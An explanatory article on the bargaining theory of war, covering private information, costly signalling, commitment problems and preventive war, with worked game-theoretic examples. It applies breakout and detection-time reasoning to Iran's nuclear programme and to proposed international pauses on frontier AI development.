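# Private information about capability as a cause of war and treaty breakdown

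## Why rational states might fail to make or keep a deal

The bargaining theory of war in political science explains wars as failed negotiations. Two states want the same thing, such as a strip of territory, and can either divide it by agreement or fight over it. Both lose something by fighting, whoever wins, so theorists ask why they did not settle beforehand. One answer is private information about capability. Each government knows things about its own strength that the other does not, and each may gain by lying about them. The same answer applies to treaties that limit weapons, since a government that can hide its strength may also be able to hide its cheating. It has recently come up in proposals for rival countries to pause the development of advanced AI.

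The standard statement of the theory is *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), by the political scientist James Fearon. Fearon set aside two familiar explanations, that leaders are irrational and that leaders collect the gains of war while soldiers and citizens bear the burdens. He asked how war could still happen between states that each act like a single sensible decision-maker. Fearon acknowledged that the parts of his answer were already in the literature, but he added a strict test. An explanation has to show why the two sides could not find, or could not keep, a deal that both preferred to fighting.

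### The bargaining range

In Fearon's example, two players can agree on how to split $100, or either can start a fight. A fight costs each player $20 and gives each an even chance of winning the full $100, so it is worth 0.5 × $100 − $20 = $30 to each. Neither should accept less than that, but any split that gives each player more than $30 leaves both better off than fighting. The players have a $40 range in which to make a deal because a fight would cost them $40 in total.

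Both players expect to profit from fighting, but fighting is still a mistake. So the fact that each side thought a war was worth it does not explain why they fought.

The general version replaces the money with a disputed good of size 1. State A gets a share x and state B gets 1 − x. If they fight, the winner takes everything. Let p be the probability that A would win, and let cA and cB be the costs of war to A and to B, both greater than zero. On average, war is worth p − cA to A and 1 − p − cB to B. A prefers a settlement to war when x is more than p − cA. B prefers it when 1 − x is more than 1 − p − cB, that is, when x is less than p + cB. Both therefore prefer a settlement when x is between p − cA and p + cB. This is the bargaining range, and its width is cA + cB, the total cost of the war. In the $100 example, p is 0.5 and each cost is 0.2, so the range runs from 0.3 to 0.7.

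The costs in this formula are relative to the value of the prize, so two states with little to win from each other have a large cA and cB even if a war would do little damage.

The result assumes that neither state prefers a coin flip for all of the good to half of it for certain, and that the good can be divided. Fearon allowed that an indivisible good could in principle cause a war, but he found this less convincing than his other explanations, because states can usually add money or concessions on other issues to compensate the side that gets less.

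### Why ignorance is not enough

Suppose each player is certain of winning. Each then values the fight at $80, and no division of $100 gives both of them $80. Disagreement about relative strength can thus leave the players with no visible bargaining range. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued that most wars begin with such a disagreement.

Fearon thought this explanation was incomplete. Rational people with the same evidence should arrive at the same odds, a principle he took from the game theorist John Harsanyi. If two rational governments disagree about who would win, at least one of them must have evidence that the other lacks. (It is plausible that analysts also draw different conclusions from the same facts because war is complicated, but that explanation relies on the limits of human reasoning.) The governments could pool their evidence, arrive at a single estimate of p, see the bargaining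 range and avoid the losses of a war. A complete explanation therefore has to include what prevents them from talking, or from believing each other when they do.

Fearon argues that rational states can fail to reach a deal when they have private information and an incentive to misrepresent it. Private information is something relevant that one side knows and the other does not, such as its true military strength. An incentive to misrepresent is a reason to exaggerate or hide that strength, in order to get better terms or keep a military advantage. Strong and weak states that want a larger share will both announce that they are strong, so a sensible listener learns nothing from the announcement. Fearon showed this in a small model in which state B can make any statement without penalty before state A makes a demand. Unless A picks its demands at random, it makes the same demand whatever B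 says, and the risk of war is the same as if B had said nothing.

A state may also have an incentive to hide its strength. Before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, Japan's leaders understood much better than Russia's how the two forces compared. Fearon argued that telling the Russians would have done no good. They had no reason to believe a boast about the quality of the Japanese army, and explaining how Japan planned to win might have spoiled the plan.

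A state that can't persuade with words may be able to do so with actions, such as mobilising troops, if they are burdensome enough that a weaker or less determined state would hesitate to copy them. But such actions can make war more likely. Without them, the uninformed side has to choose a demand without knowing how much the other would concede, and the demand with the best average outcome for it may carry some chance of war.

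### Capability, resolve and plain uncertainty

The private information can be about a state's capability (its power to win) or its resolve (its willingness to bear the costs of fighting over what is at stake). In the formula, capability affects p and resolve affects c.

Suppose player B secretly has a 70 percent chance of winning instead of 50. The least B will accept rises from $30 to $50, and the least A should accept falls from $30 to $10, so the range of deals both should accept shifts in B's favor. Suppose instead that the odds are even but fighting would feel to B like a loss of only $5. B's minimum rises to $45 and A's stays at $30. The two sides can then agree about who is stronger and still fight, because A does not know how little B minds a fight. German leaders misjudged Russia's resolve in July 1914, when they discounted its warnings as bluster.

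For arms agreements the difference is practical. Inspectors can count missiles or machines, and they have no comparable way to measure determination.

Private information also differs from shared uncertainty, which both sides have equally and neither can exploit. In the original $100 example, neither player knows who would win the fight, but there is still a bargaining range. Similarly, if two states are equally unsure how a new weapon will perform, they can both bargain on the same average estimate. Shared uncertainty may even help. Fearon pointed out that when both sides dislike risk, they prefer some deals to fighting even if the fight itself costs nothing.

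Real cases usually involve both private information and uncertainty that the two sides share. A government knows more about its own weapons programme than its rivals do, but it is also unsure of some things about the programme.

### Deals that nobody can promise to keep

A commitment problem arises when everyone can see in advance that one side would later have both the power and the motive to break a deal. It can arise even when neither side has private information.

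A longer version of the $100 game illustrates Fearon's model of preventive war. The two players now divide a new $100 in each of three years. If they fight in the first year, each pays $20 and has an even chance of winning all $300. From the second year on, A is certain to win any fight. B can expect 0.5 × $300 − $20 = $130 from fighting at once. If B waits, it can get at most the first year's $100, because A will have no reason to give it anything later, so B attacks. Both players would prefer an even split every year, which would give each of them $150, but A cannot commit in advance to keep sharing once it is strong.

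Both players in this example know every number. B fears the terms it would have to accept in later years, not an attack. More information would not save this deal, whereas a trusted and complete disclosure could save one that fails over private information.

Arms agreements are open to both kinds of failure. A party that cheats in secret is building the future strength that makes its promises worthless, and the other parties may not find out until it is too late to act. Whether they find out in time depends on how long cheating takes compared with how long it takes to detect and respond to it.

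### Breakout, detection and response

Breakout time is how long a party that starts to cheat needs to reach the capability the agreement was meant to deny it. Detection time is how long the other parties need to discover the cheating. The response window is the time after discovery in which those parties can still respond effectively. If breakout takes twelve months and discovery takes four, eight months remain, so a response that takes ten months to organise would come too late.

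Nuclear negotiations with Iran made these ideas familiar. The Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026), a briefing for the US Congress, uses "breakout" to mean producing enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Such uranium typically contains about 90 percent uranium-235, against less than 5 percent in fuel for power reactors, and Iran uses centrifuges to raise the share. The 2015 nuclear deal between Iran and six world powers aimed to keep the time needed for breakout at a year or more. According to the Arms Control Association's *Appendix D*, a guide to calculating that time, the deal did this mainly by limiting Iran to 5,060 enriching centrifuges for ten years and to a 300-kilogram stockpile of low-enriched uranium. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran later exceeded its limits. By March 2022, the American estimate of breakout time had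 fallen to as little as one week.

The year was meant to give other countries time to detect a breakout and respond. Colin Kahl, in a paper for the think tank CNAS, defined a breakout capability as the point at which Iran could produce the material too quickly or too secretly for them to do so. US officials have long judged treaties by a similar standard. Ford (2009), in *FMCT Verification*, traces it to the negotiator Paul Nitze, who in the 1980s called verification effective if it would reveal any militarily significant violation early enough for the United States to deny the other side the benefit. The National Interest's *12 Months Is Not Enough Time to Stop an Iranian Nuclear Breakout* argued from the previous eleven years of dealing with Iran that detecting a violation and responding to it would probably take more than a year.

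The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, also uses "detection time" to mean the time available to discover a violation. It plans inspections around how fast a state could turn its material into bomb components, which is seven to ten days for highly enriched uranium metal and three to twelve months for low-enriched uranium. Whether an agreement is safe depends on whether the other parties can discover a violation in the time available.

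Even for uranium, outsiders do not know the breakout time exactly. The Congressional Research Service notes that American analysts calculated the one-year figure for Iran's declared plants only, though the US government thought Iran more likely to use covert ones. Estimates also depend on which end point the analyst chooses. CSIS's *Disruption or Dismantlement* reports that US intelligence estimated Iran would need one to two weeks to produce the uranium and at least three more months to build a deliverable weapon, while Israel's Mossad thought Iran could build a crude device in 15 days. The two governments agreed that Iran's stockpile and centrifuges made a rapid breakout possible.

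The same terms carry over to an agreement to pause frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems of the day. Breakout time becomes the time a country would need, after secretly resuming development, to reach the level of AI that the pause forbids. Detection time is how long the others take to discover, say, an undeclared data centre or a hidden training run. They could respond with sanctions or by restarting their own programmes. The economist Li Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, writes the condition for a pause between a leading country and a follower as an inequality: detection delay plus the time needed to restart must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up with the leader's frozen position. (Gan counts the response window from the start of the cheating and takes off the restart time, so that discovery has to fall inside it. The comparison comes out the same.)

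AI breakout time is harder to estimate than nuclear breakout time. Analysts can work out enrichment time from the number of centrifuges and the size of the stockpile. AI systems help build their successors, so progress may speed up, and a small error about the starting point can become a large error in the estimated breakout time. For this reason, *AI Breakout Time*, a September 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, recommends aiming for two to three years. Its author would rather have a pause with an estimated breakout time of three years that turns out to be one year than an estimated one year that turns out to be four months. Breakout time may also shrink while everyone complies, because the stock of computing power keeps growing. In Gan's illustrative calibration, catch-up time falls from 12 months to under 6 in the first two years of a pause.

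*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, describes how leaders might have to weigh the risk that a covert project is under way against the risk of abandoning the agreement and building the forbidden system themselves. If nobody outside a country knows its AI breakout time, is that alone enough to wreck an agreement?

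Fearon's distinctions suggest that uncertainty about a country's breakout time need not be a private information problem. If the country doesn't know its own breakout time either, the uncertainty is shared, and shared uncertainty did no harm in the $100 game. But that game ends once the players agree on a split, while a pause has to hold month after month between parties who can't be sure they would have time to react. If the country does know, much depends on what it gains by misleading the others. It could overstate its breakout time to reassure them or understate it to gain leverage. If everyone knew that breakout takes one month and detection takes three, the agreement would still be in serious trouble, because of a commitment problem. So an agreement that fails while breakout time is unknown may have failed because the time was short, rather than because it was unknown.

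## Bargaining when one side's strength is hidden

Political scientists often study private information with a game in which one state makes a single demand and the other either accepts it or fights. The game leaves out most of diplomacy, but it is enough to explain why a sensible government might knowingly risk a war it would rather avoid.

### One demand, two possible opponents

State A demands a share of a disputed good worth 1. State B is either weak or strong, and only B knows which. A would beat a weak B with probability 0.7 and a strong B with probability 0.4. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1.

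A weak B would win a war with probability 0.3, so fighting is worth 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.2 to it. It will accept any demand that leaves it at least 0.2, so A can demand up to 0.8. A strong B would win with probability 0.6, so fighting is worth 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 to it, and A can demand only up to 0.5.

No other demand makes sense for A. If it asked for 0.7, a strong B would still fight, and a weak B would keep 0.1 that it was willing to give up. If it asked for 0.9, both types would fight. If it asked for less than 0.5, it would concede more than it needed to and gain nothing in return.

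| A's demand | What A gets if B is weak | What A gets if B is strong |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (safe) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.8 (risky) | 0.8 | War, worth 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 |

Let q be the probability A assigns to B being strong. On average, the risky demand is worth 0.8 × (1 − q) + 0.3 × q, or 0.8 − 0.5q, which is more than 0.5 whenever q is below 0.6. So A should take the risk even if A thinks B is somewhat more likely to be strong than weak.

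The general rule comes from comparing what A could gain and lose by gambling. If B is weak, the risky demand gets A an extra 0.3, which is the gap between its two chances of winning. If B is strong, A ends up with 0.3 instead of 0.5, and the missing 0.2 is the total cost of the war. (A loses B's costs as well as its own because the safe demand would have let A pocket what B saves by not fighting.) A therefore gambles when (1 − q) × gap is greater than q × total costs. Rearranging gives the threshold that Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), state for this game:

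threshold = gap in winning chances ÷ (gap in winning chances + A's war costs + B's war costs)

Here the threshold is 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.1) = 0.6. If war costs each side 0.2 instead of 0.1, it falls to 0.3 ÷ 0.7, or about 0.43. A is more careful when war costs more and bolder when the gap between the two possible opponents is wider.

A small change in A's beliefs can sharply change the risk of war. If A thinks there is a 59 percent chance that B is strong, A gambles, and the chance of war is 59 percent. At 61 percent, A makes the safe demand and there is no war.

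A does worse when B knows its own type. Suppose the chance that B is strong is 0.5 and neither side knows B's type. Both then put A's chance of winning at 0.55, B will accept a demand of 0.65, and A gets 0.65 without a fight. If B does know, A makes the risky demand and can expect only 0.55. B gets 0.35 on average in either case, so A bears the whole expected cost of the war, which is 0.1.

### What B can say and do about it

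B's announcements about its strength do not help A, because both types of B would claim to be strong. If A believed them, a weak B would keep 0.5 by lying and only 0.2 by telling the truth. Game theorists call such announcements, which carry no direct penalty for lying, cheap talk. Fearon allowed for an exception when states expect to meet again in similar disputes, because a state caught bluffing may lose a reputation it needs later.

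A costly action can be more convincing, but only if it hurts a weak B more than a strong one. Suppose instead that the two sides settle in the middle of the bargaining range once A knows B's type. B then keeps 0.6 if A thinks it is strong and 0.3 if A thinks it is weak. A military parade that is equally expensive for both types would not help, because a weak B gains 0.3 by passing for strong, while a strong B gains only 0.1 compared with fighting. Any parade expensive enough to deter a weak B would also deter a strong one.

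Mobilising troops can work better because it may set off a war, and war is worse for a weak B than for a strong one. A weak B that mobilises gets 0.6 if there is peace and 0.2 if there is war. Staying at home gives it 0.3, so it will prefer that only if mobilising carries at least a 75 percent chance of war. A strong B would still mobilise at 75 percent, because it would expect 0.75 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.6 = 0.525, slightly more than the 0.5 it could get by fighting.

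A can now tell the two types apart, but this brings a 75 percent chance of war whenever B is strong. If A had thought from the start that B was probably strong, and B had been unable to signal, A could have made the safe demand and avoided war entirely. The chance of war is extreme here because a weak B has so much to gain from bluffing, but the example illustrates Fearon's warning that costly signals can make war more likely.

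Besides mobilisation, Fearon's list of costly signals includes building weapons, signing alliances, keeping troops abroad and making public threats that would hurt a leader politically at home if they proved empty. He also thought states sometimes fight to send a signal. A rising state may look for a war to show it is stronger than others realise, and a state that seems to be declining may do so to show it is still strong.

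B may also prefer to hide its strength. Suppose B has a secret plan that gives it a 0.6 chance of winning, but A could reduce that chance to 0.5 if it knew about the plan. If B reveals the plan, A demands 0.6 and B keeps 0.4. If B says nothing and fights, it gets 0.5. So B stays silent, and A may make the risky demand without knowing how strong B is. Japan was in a similar position before its war with Russia in 1904. A state that is arming in secret may also worry that its rival will attack before the weapons are ready.

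Fearon wrote in 1995 that theorists had not yet worked out the logic of concealment, but he thought concealment could plausibly explain some disagreements about relative power.

### Why hidden strength is worse than hidden resolve

B's private information could instead be about its resolve. A then knows the odds of winning but not how much B minds fighting. If B refuses a demand, A learns that B minds fighting less than A had hoped, but A's own prospects in the war don't change.

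When B's strength is hidden, a refusal also lowers the value A should expect from war. Fighting a weak B would be worth 0.6 to A, but a weak B accepts the demand. Only a strong B refuses, so any war that follows is worth just 0.3 to A.

Fey and Ramsay, in *Uncertainty and Incentives in Crisis Bargaining* (2011), give historical examples of uncertainty about an opponent's resolve and about its strength. In the 1930s the British Foreign Office was fairly well informed about German armaments but did not know how far Hitler would go. In 1973 Egypt and Syria had little doubt that Israel would fight but did not know how well its army would cope with a surprise attack on two fronts.

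The difference affects whether any bargaining procedure could always avoid war. Fey and Ramsay considered all procedures in which agreements are voluntary, including arbitration, mediation and long exchanges of offers, not just a single demand by one side. Voluntary here means that a state can always fight instead of accepting terms that it expects to be worse than war.

If the costs of war are the only private information, an arbitrator can guarantee peace by offering each state a share equal to its chance of winning. Suppose both states know that A would win with probability 0.55. The arbitrator proposes that A take 0.55 of the disputed good and B take 0.45. Fighting would bring each state the same amount on average, minus its costs, so both accept, however large or small those costs are.

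Fey and Ramsay showed that under any procedure that always avoids war, a state that hardly minds fighting gets no better terms, on average, than a state that dreads it. If the determined state did get more, the other would pretend to be determined too. A state can therefore profit from its resolve only where there is some risk of fighting. Even when a peaceful procedure exists, states may not use it, because a government that can make a take-it-or-leave-it demand may prefer to risk war for better terms.

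If strength is private, the arbitrator has no commonly known number to propose. Fey and Ramsay proved that when the costs of war are low enough, no procedure can guarantee peace. A theorem called the revelation principle let them prove this without examining every possible negotiation. For any way of playing a negotiation in which neither side could do better by changing its own behavior, there is a simpler procedure with the same results. Each side reports its type to a mediator, who imposes whatever the negotiation would have led to, and neither side gains by lying. So if no procedure of this kind always keeps the peace, no negotiation does either.

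If the mediator's rule never leads to war, a state risks nothing by lying, so it reports whatever gets it the best terms. The rule can discourage lying only by giving a state the same terms on average whatever its strength, and those terms have to be acceptable to the state even at its strongest.

The strongest types of two states, A and B, may together require more than the whole good they are dividing. Suppose the good is worth 1. The strongest type of A, not knowing which type of B it faces, expects to win a war with probability 0.7, and the strongest type of B expects to win with probability 0.6. A peaceful settlement has to give each state at least its expected chance of winning minus its war costs. Since these chances add up to 1.3, such a settlement is possible only if the two states' costs total at least 0.3. If war costs each of them 0.1, they require 1.1 between them, so every bargaining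 procedure carries some risk of war.

In general, the critical level of costs is the amount by which the two strongest types' expectations add up to more than 1. Above that level, a fixed settlement that satisfies both will keep the peace. Below it, an outside power could cover the shortfall with a subsidy (0.1 in this example), but Fey and Ramsay warned that the subsidy could approach the value of the whole prize.

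The same reasoning divides the original game, where only B's strength is hidden, into three cases:

- If the chance that B is strong is below one third, no procedure can guarantee peace. A expects more from fighting an unknown B than the 0.5 that a strong B would leave it.
- Between one third and 0.6, A would gamble if it could set the terms. A mediator could prevent the war by proposing an even split with fighting as the only alternative, because both sides would accept.
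- Above 0.6, A makes the safe demand without any help.

The theorem rules out a procedure with no risk of war, but it does not imply that the risk must be large.

### Can rational states agree to disagree?

The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people who start from the same beliefs cannot "agree to disagree". If they know each other's estimates of an event's probability, know that they know them, and so on, the estimates must be equal. This is a problem for Blainey's view that wars begin when both sides are optimistic, because a government that sees its rival preparing to fight learns that the rival probably has favorable information about its own strength. The government should then become less confident.

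Fey and Ramsay, in *Mutual Optimism and War* (2007), turned this into an objection. In their example, Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own result. They can then bet on who has the higher number, but only if both agree, and each pays a small fee to play. Alice might think a 4 is good enough, since it beats three of the six numbers and loses to only two. But Bob will reason the same way and refuse to bet on a 3 or less. If he agrees, he has at least a 4, so Alice's 4 can't win. Once neither of them bets on a 4, a 5 is no longer good enough either. That leaves only sixes, and two sixes are a tie that costs both players the fee, so they never bet.

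Fey and Ramsay proved a similar result for war. In their games, war happens only if both states stand firm, and either can choose a negotiated settlement instead. The settlement may depend on how strong the states are but not on which of them asked for it. Under these conditions, rational states that begin with the same beliefs never fight. The result also holds under some kinds of faulty reasoning, such as ignoring bad news.

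They also objected that the game allows only one demand. When B refuses to give up 0.8, A realises that B is strong. A would now much rather settle for 0.5 than fight for 0.3, but the rules don't allow it to make another offer. Two states that could communicate would resume negotiating at this point.

Slantchev and Tarar disagreed, reading the game with one demand as a model of mutual optimism. A is optimistic when it thinks B is probably weak enough to justify the risky demand, and B is optimistic when it is strong. War happens exactly when both are optimistic.

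One criticism of Fey and Ramsay's model is that it rules out war by letting either side impose peace. Suppose two equally matched states would each get 0.25 from a war, and the available settlement gives the first state 0.8 and the second 0.2. The second state would rather fight, but in Fey and Ramsay's game it can't, because the first state chooses to negotiate. Neither state has private information in this example, so the peace doesn't depend on what they believe.

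A hotline has the same problem if it can always stop a war. Slantchev and Tarar modelled a state that is content with the status quo and can reopen talks whenever its unhappy rival decides to fight. War never occurs in this model, but the contented state never concedes anything, so its rival has to live with terms it finds worse than fighting.

They also pointed out that A may not learn enough from one refusal to avoid war. Suppose B could be weak, moderate or very strong, with a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of winning, and each side's war costs are again 0.1. A thinks there is a one-third chance that B is moderate and a 30 percent chance that it is very strong. A's best demand is 0.85, which only a weak B will accept. If B refuses, the chance that it is very strong rises to 47 percent. If A could then make one more take-it-or-leave-it demand, it would ask for 0.6, and a very strong B would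 still fight.

The reply is most convincing about the dice. Agreeing to bet is reliable evidence of a good roll, because a player with a bad roll gains nothing by agreeing. But a weak state in a crisis can gain by looking ready to fight, because its rival may back down. Its show of readiness could therefore be a bluff, so the chain of reasoning that stops Alice and Bob from betting can't begin.

Fey and Ramsay (2011), in *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight*, still held that mutual optimism does not explain war. They argued that when either side can start a war, war and mutual optimism can each occur without the other. Whether they are right depends on what counts as optimism. In the original game, suppose the chance that B is strong is 0.5. Fighting an unknown B is worth 0.45 to A on average, so A prefers the safe 0.5 to a war and in that sense is not optimistic about fighting. A still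 makes the risky demand because it hopes that B will give in, and it is optimistic by Slantchev and Tarar's definition.

Much of this dispute is therefore about terminology. Fey and Ramsay never denied that private information can lead to war. The practical disagreement is about how much time a government has to withdraw a demand after the other side refuses it, and whether it can make a better offer before the other side attacks.

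### Delay instead of war

If the states can keep making offers, a wrong guess may only delay agreement. A can open with a high demand and lower it later, or B can make a counteroffer. But if B expects a better offer, it has a reason to refuse the first one even if it is weak, so A learns less about B's strength from the refusal.

Bahar Leventoğlu and Ahmer Tarar studied such a game in 2008. In the standard version, the states take turns making offers, and a state cannot go to war in a round when it makes the offer. As Fey and Ramsay describe it, Leventoğlu and Tarar dropped that restriction and found equilibria with no war. Both types of B either accept A's first offer or reject it and make the same counteroffer, which A accepts. The states reach agreement with at most some delay, and A does not learn which type it is facing.

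Fey and Ramsay had cited an earlier version of this work as evidence that the gamble depends on somewhat arbitrary rules. Tarar himself drew a narrower conclusion in his later paper with Slantchev. They say the gamble is the only equilibrium when one side has all the bargaining power. When both have some, there are several equilibria, and only some of them are peaceful. So private information need not lead to war, but it still can even when the sides make repeated offers.

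In Leventoğlu and Tarar's game, the hidden information is about B's costs of fighting, which is an easier case than hidden strength. Delay can replace some wars, but it cannot rule out all of them when strength is hidden and the costs of war are low enough. Fey and Ramsay's theorem covers repeated offers under those conditions, and they report that it still holds if reaching a settlement wastes some of the prize.

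### Finding out one's own strength

So far B has known its own strength from the start. Governments often have to learn theirs through exercises, weapons tests or proxy wars. Russia, for example, held its Zapad exercises in 1999 partly to judge how aggressive its foreign policy should be. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models this learning as a choice. B at first knows no more about its strength than A does, but can spend resources to learn it before A makes its demand. A cannot see whether B has done so.

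If B never learned how strong it was, neither side would know, and A could avoid war by demanding the most that a B of average strength would accept. But that demand would leave B indifferent between accepting and fighting, which is when B would gain the most from finding out its strength.

What happens next depends on how much it costs to learn. Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.6, and war costs each side 0.1. The formulas in the paper then give these results:

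| Cost of learning, as a share of the prize | What B does | A's demand | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7% | Always learns | 0.60 | 33% |
| From 1.7% to 3.75% | Sometimes learns | Rises from 0.60 towards 0.65 | Rises from 33% towards 43% |
| Above 3.75% | Never learns | 0.65 | 0% |

War is most likely when learning is moderately expensive, even though B learns its own strength less often than when learning is cheap. A knows that B may not have learned its strength, so A demands more, and B is then more likely to refuse if it has learned that it is strong. In this example, the extra refusals raise the risk of war by more than the drop in learning lowers it. Gibilisco and colleagues prove that this is always true when uncertainty is small compared with the costs of war.

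When uncertainty is large, moderate learning costs are still the most dangerous, but for a different reason. Satisfying the strongest possible B would now require A to concede so much that A makes a harsher demand of a B that knows its strength than of one that doesn't. Since A can't tell whether B has learned its strength, it sometimes makes the harsher demand of a B that hasn't, which refuses outright. Had B learned its strength, it might have found that it was weak and accepted, so private knowledge can prevent a war in this case.

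In some versions of the model, greater initial uncertainty can also lower the risk of war because it encourages B to gather information. This happens only if B learns mainly about its own costs, and never if it learns only about relative strength.

Only B can investigate in this model, and it can't prove to A whether it has. The results still complicate any attempt to test the bargaining theory. Researchers often check whether wars are more common where states have more private information. Gibilisco and colleagues point out that if governments choose how much to learn about themselves, that correlation could be positive or negative without counting for or against the theory.

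## Secret arming and preventive attack

A state may worry less about how strong its rival is today than about how strong the rival will be in a few years. A preventive attack is meant to stop a rival from becoming stronger. It can happen even when neither side hides anything, but secrecy changes who attacks, when, and on what evidence.

### A rise in power that everyone can see

In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) worked out how large and fast a shift in power has to be to cause a war between states that know everything about each other. Suppose a rising state, B, and a state that might attack it, A, divide a good worth 1 every year. A war would permanently destroy a fifth of the good, and the winner would take the rest every year from then on. A would win a war with probability 0.7 this year but only 0.3 from next year on. Both states value a benefit next year at 90 percent of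 the same benefit this year, so receiving the whole good every year, starting this year, is worth 10 today.

If A attacks now, it can expect 0.7 × 0.8 × 10 = 5.6. If A waits, B can give it at most the whole good this year, worth 1. From next year, B could get 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 a year by fighting, so A has to leave B that much and keeps 0.44 a year. Waiting is therefore worth at most 1 + 0.9 × 4.4 = 4.96, which is less than 5.6, so A attacks.

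If A's chance of winning instead falls by the same 40 points at 10 points a year, B can concede the whole good for four years before its rise is complete. B will do so because it expects to get more later. Waiting is then worth 6.3 to A, and there is no war.

The size of the shift matters as well as its speed. In Powell's model, if the whole shift happens at once and the states are patient enough, war follows when the shift exceeds the share of the good that fighting destroys divided by the share that survives. In this example, fighting destroys 20 percent of the good, so the shift has to exceed 0.2 ÷ 0.8, or 25 percentage points.

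Powell used this kind of model to point out a limit of explanations based on private information. In the standard models, a fully informed state would always rather concede what its rival demands than fight. Britain was deeply unsure about Hitler's aims for much of the 1930s. Learning more about them brought war closer, because Britain became more confident that it was unwilling to satisfy him.

### When arming is a choice

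In Powell's example, B grows stronger without deciding to. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro 2013) argues that shifts large and fast enough to create a serious danger of war almost always come from a decision to arm, rather than from one economy growing faster than another.

Economic growth tends to shift power gradually, and a rising state can more easily offset a gradual shift with concessions. Kocher, in *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, gives the example of Japan and Germany. Their economies grew quickly relative to America's in the 1980s, but the United States never treated them as security threats. A nuclear weapon, by contrast, would have made Iran safe from an American invasion for the first time, even though Iran's economy was not catching up with America's.

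If B chooses whether to arm, A may be able to deter it. Debs and Monteiro's basic game has two rounds. B first decides whether to pay for new weapons, which will make it stronger only in the second round. A may fail to detect arming, but it never sees false evidence of arming. A then either attacks, which stops the weapons from arriving, or makes B an offer.

Suppose arming reduces B's payoff by 0.1 but would give B an extra 0.4 of the good in the second round, taken from A's share. An attack leaves A 0.2 worse off in the first round than a peaceful offer would. A would therefore attack if it were sure B was arming.

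If A always detects arming, B would lose 0.1 by arming, and A would attack before B gained anything. So B doesn't arm, and A has no reason to attack because the shift in power that would have caused a war never begins.

If A never detects arming, the game has an equilibrium only when both states act unpredictably. If B were certain to arm, A would attack, and B would gain nothing from its weapons. If B were certain not to arm, A would not attack, so B would gain by arming. In equilibrium, B arms half the time, so A expects to lose 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 by waiting, the same as it would lose by attacking. A attacks three quarters of the time, so B expects to gain 0.25 × 0.4 = 0.1 by arming, which equals the cost of the weapons.

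Debs and Monteiro's formulas give these results when A detects B's arming only some of the time. A war counts as mistaken if B was not arming.

| Chance that A detects arming | B arms | A attacks without proof | Chance of war | Share of wars that are mistaken |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 75% | 75% | 50% |
| 25% | 57% | 67% | 71% | 40% |
| 50% | 67% | 50% | 67% | 25% |
| 70% | 77% | 17% | 62% | 6% |
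| 75% or more | Never | Never | 0% | None |

Better detection mostly helps by reducing mistaken wars, until it is good enough to prevent all wars. That happens when A has a 75 percent chance of detecting that B has armed. B would then get away with arming at most a quarter of the time, and a quarter of the 0.4 it would gain is no more than the weapons cost. Just below 75 percent, B arms more often than it would if A could not detect arming at all, because A seldom attacks without proof.

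The model requires A to be unsure whether B is arming. A comment under Kocher's article quotes an objection by the political scientist David Lake that nearly everyone in the American government was convinced in 2003 that Iraq was arming.

### Why more effective attacks are more often mistaken

In a longer version of their game, Debs and Monteiro let B arm again once the effects of an attack wear off. They used it to test whether an attack that sets a weapons programme back by ten years is safer for everyone than one that sets it back by two. The longer setback might be safer because it would give B less reason to arm.

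Suppose both states value next year's benefits at 90 percent of this year's, and A detects arming half the time. New weapons would get B an extra 0.4 of the good every year. They cost B 0.9 of one year's good, and an attack costs A 0.5 of one year's good. The formulas then give:

| How long an attack stops B from arming | B arms in a given year | A attacks without proof | Share of attacks that are mistaken |
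|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 17% | 50% | 76% |
| 10 years | 5% | 50% | 93% |

B arms less often when the effects of an attack would last longer, because otherwise A would gain by attacking every time. But when A has no proof that B is arming, it attacks just as often as before. That rate has to leave B indifferent between arming and not arming, so it depends on what the weapons cost B and what B gains from them, neither of which has changed. A therefore attacks nearly as often in total, and a larger share of its attacks hit B when it was not arming.

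A could instead give B a share of the good each year to stay disarmed. In this example, B would want about 9 percent beyond what its present strength gets it. If an attack would stop B from arming for two years, A would give up to 17 percent, so a deal can prevent war. If an attack would stop B for ten years, A would give no more than 7 percent, and the deal fails. Making attacks more effective can therefore turn a stable peace into a situation where most attacks are mistaken.

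Coe, in the dissertation cited below, doubted that governments randomize as these equilibria require. But A can be unsure about B's weapons simply because nobody knows in advance how long a difficult technology will take to develop.

### Waiting while a rival makes progress

*Arms Diffusion and War* (Bas and Coe 2012) models a state known to be working on a weapon that it could complete at any time. In the model, a large shift in power is not enough to cause war, because the state's rival may prefer to put off the losses of war if the shift probably won't come soon.

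Suppose A would beat B with probability 0.95 now and 0.60 once B has the weapon. If they fight, each state loses 0.05 of the disputed good every year from then on, and both value next year's benefits at 95 percent of this year's. Fighting is therefore worth 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90 a year to A. While B is still working on the weapon, it will let A have the whole good, because B would gain nothing from a war (0.05 − 0.05 = 0) and expects to do better later. A therefore gets 1.00 in a year of waiting, 0.10 more than it would get that year by fighting.

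If A waits, B may succeed in the meantime. B could then get 0.40 − 0.05 = 0.35 a year by fighting, so A would have to concede that much and keep 0.65. This is 0.25 a year less than A could have had by attacking. Over all future years, that loss is worth 0.25 × 19 = 4.75 today. A should therefore wait if B's chance of success this year multiplied by 4.75 is less than 0.10, which means a chance below 2.1 percent.

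If A lost 0.15 a year from war instead of 0.05, the same calculation would give a threshold of 7 percent. If the two states' combined losses from the war exceeded the 35 points that B stands to gain, A would never attack, even if B were certain to succeed tomorrow.

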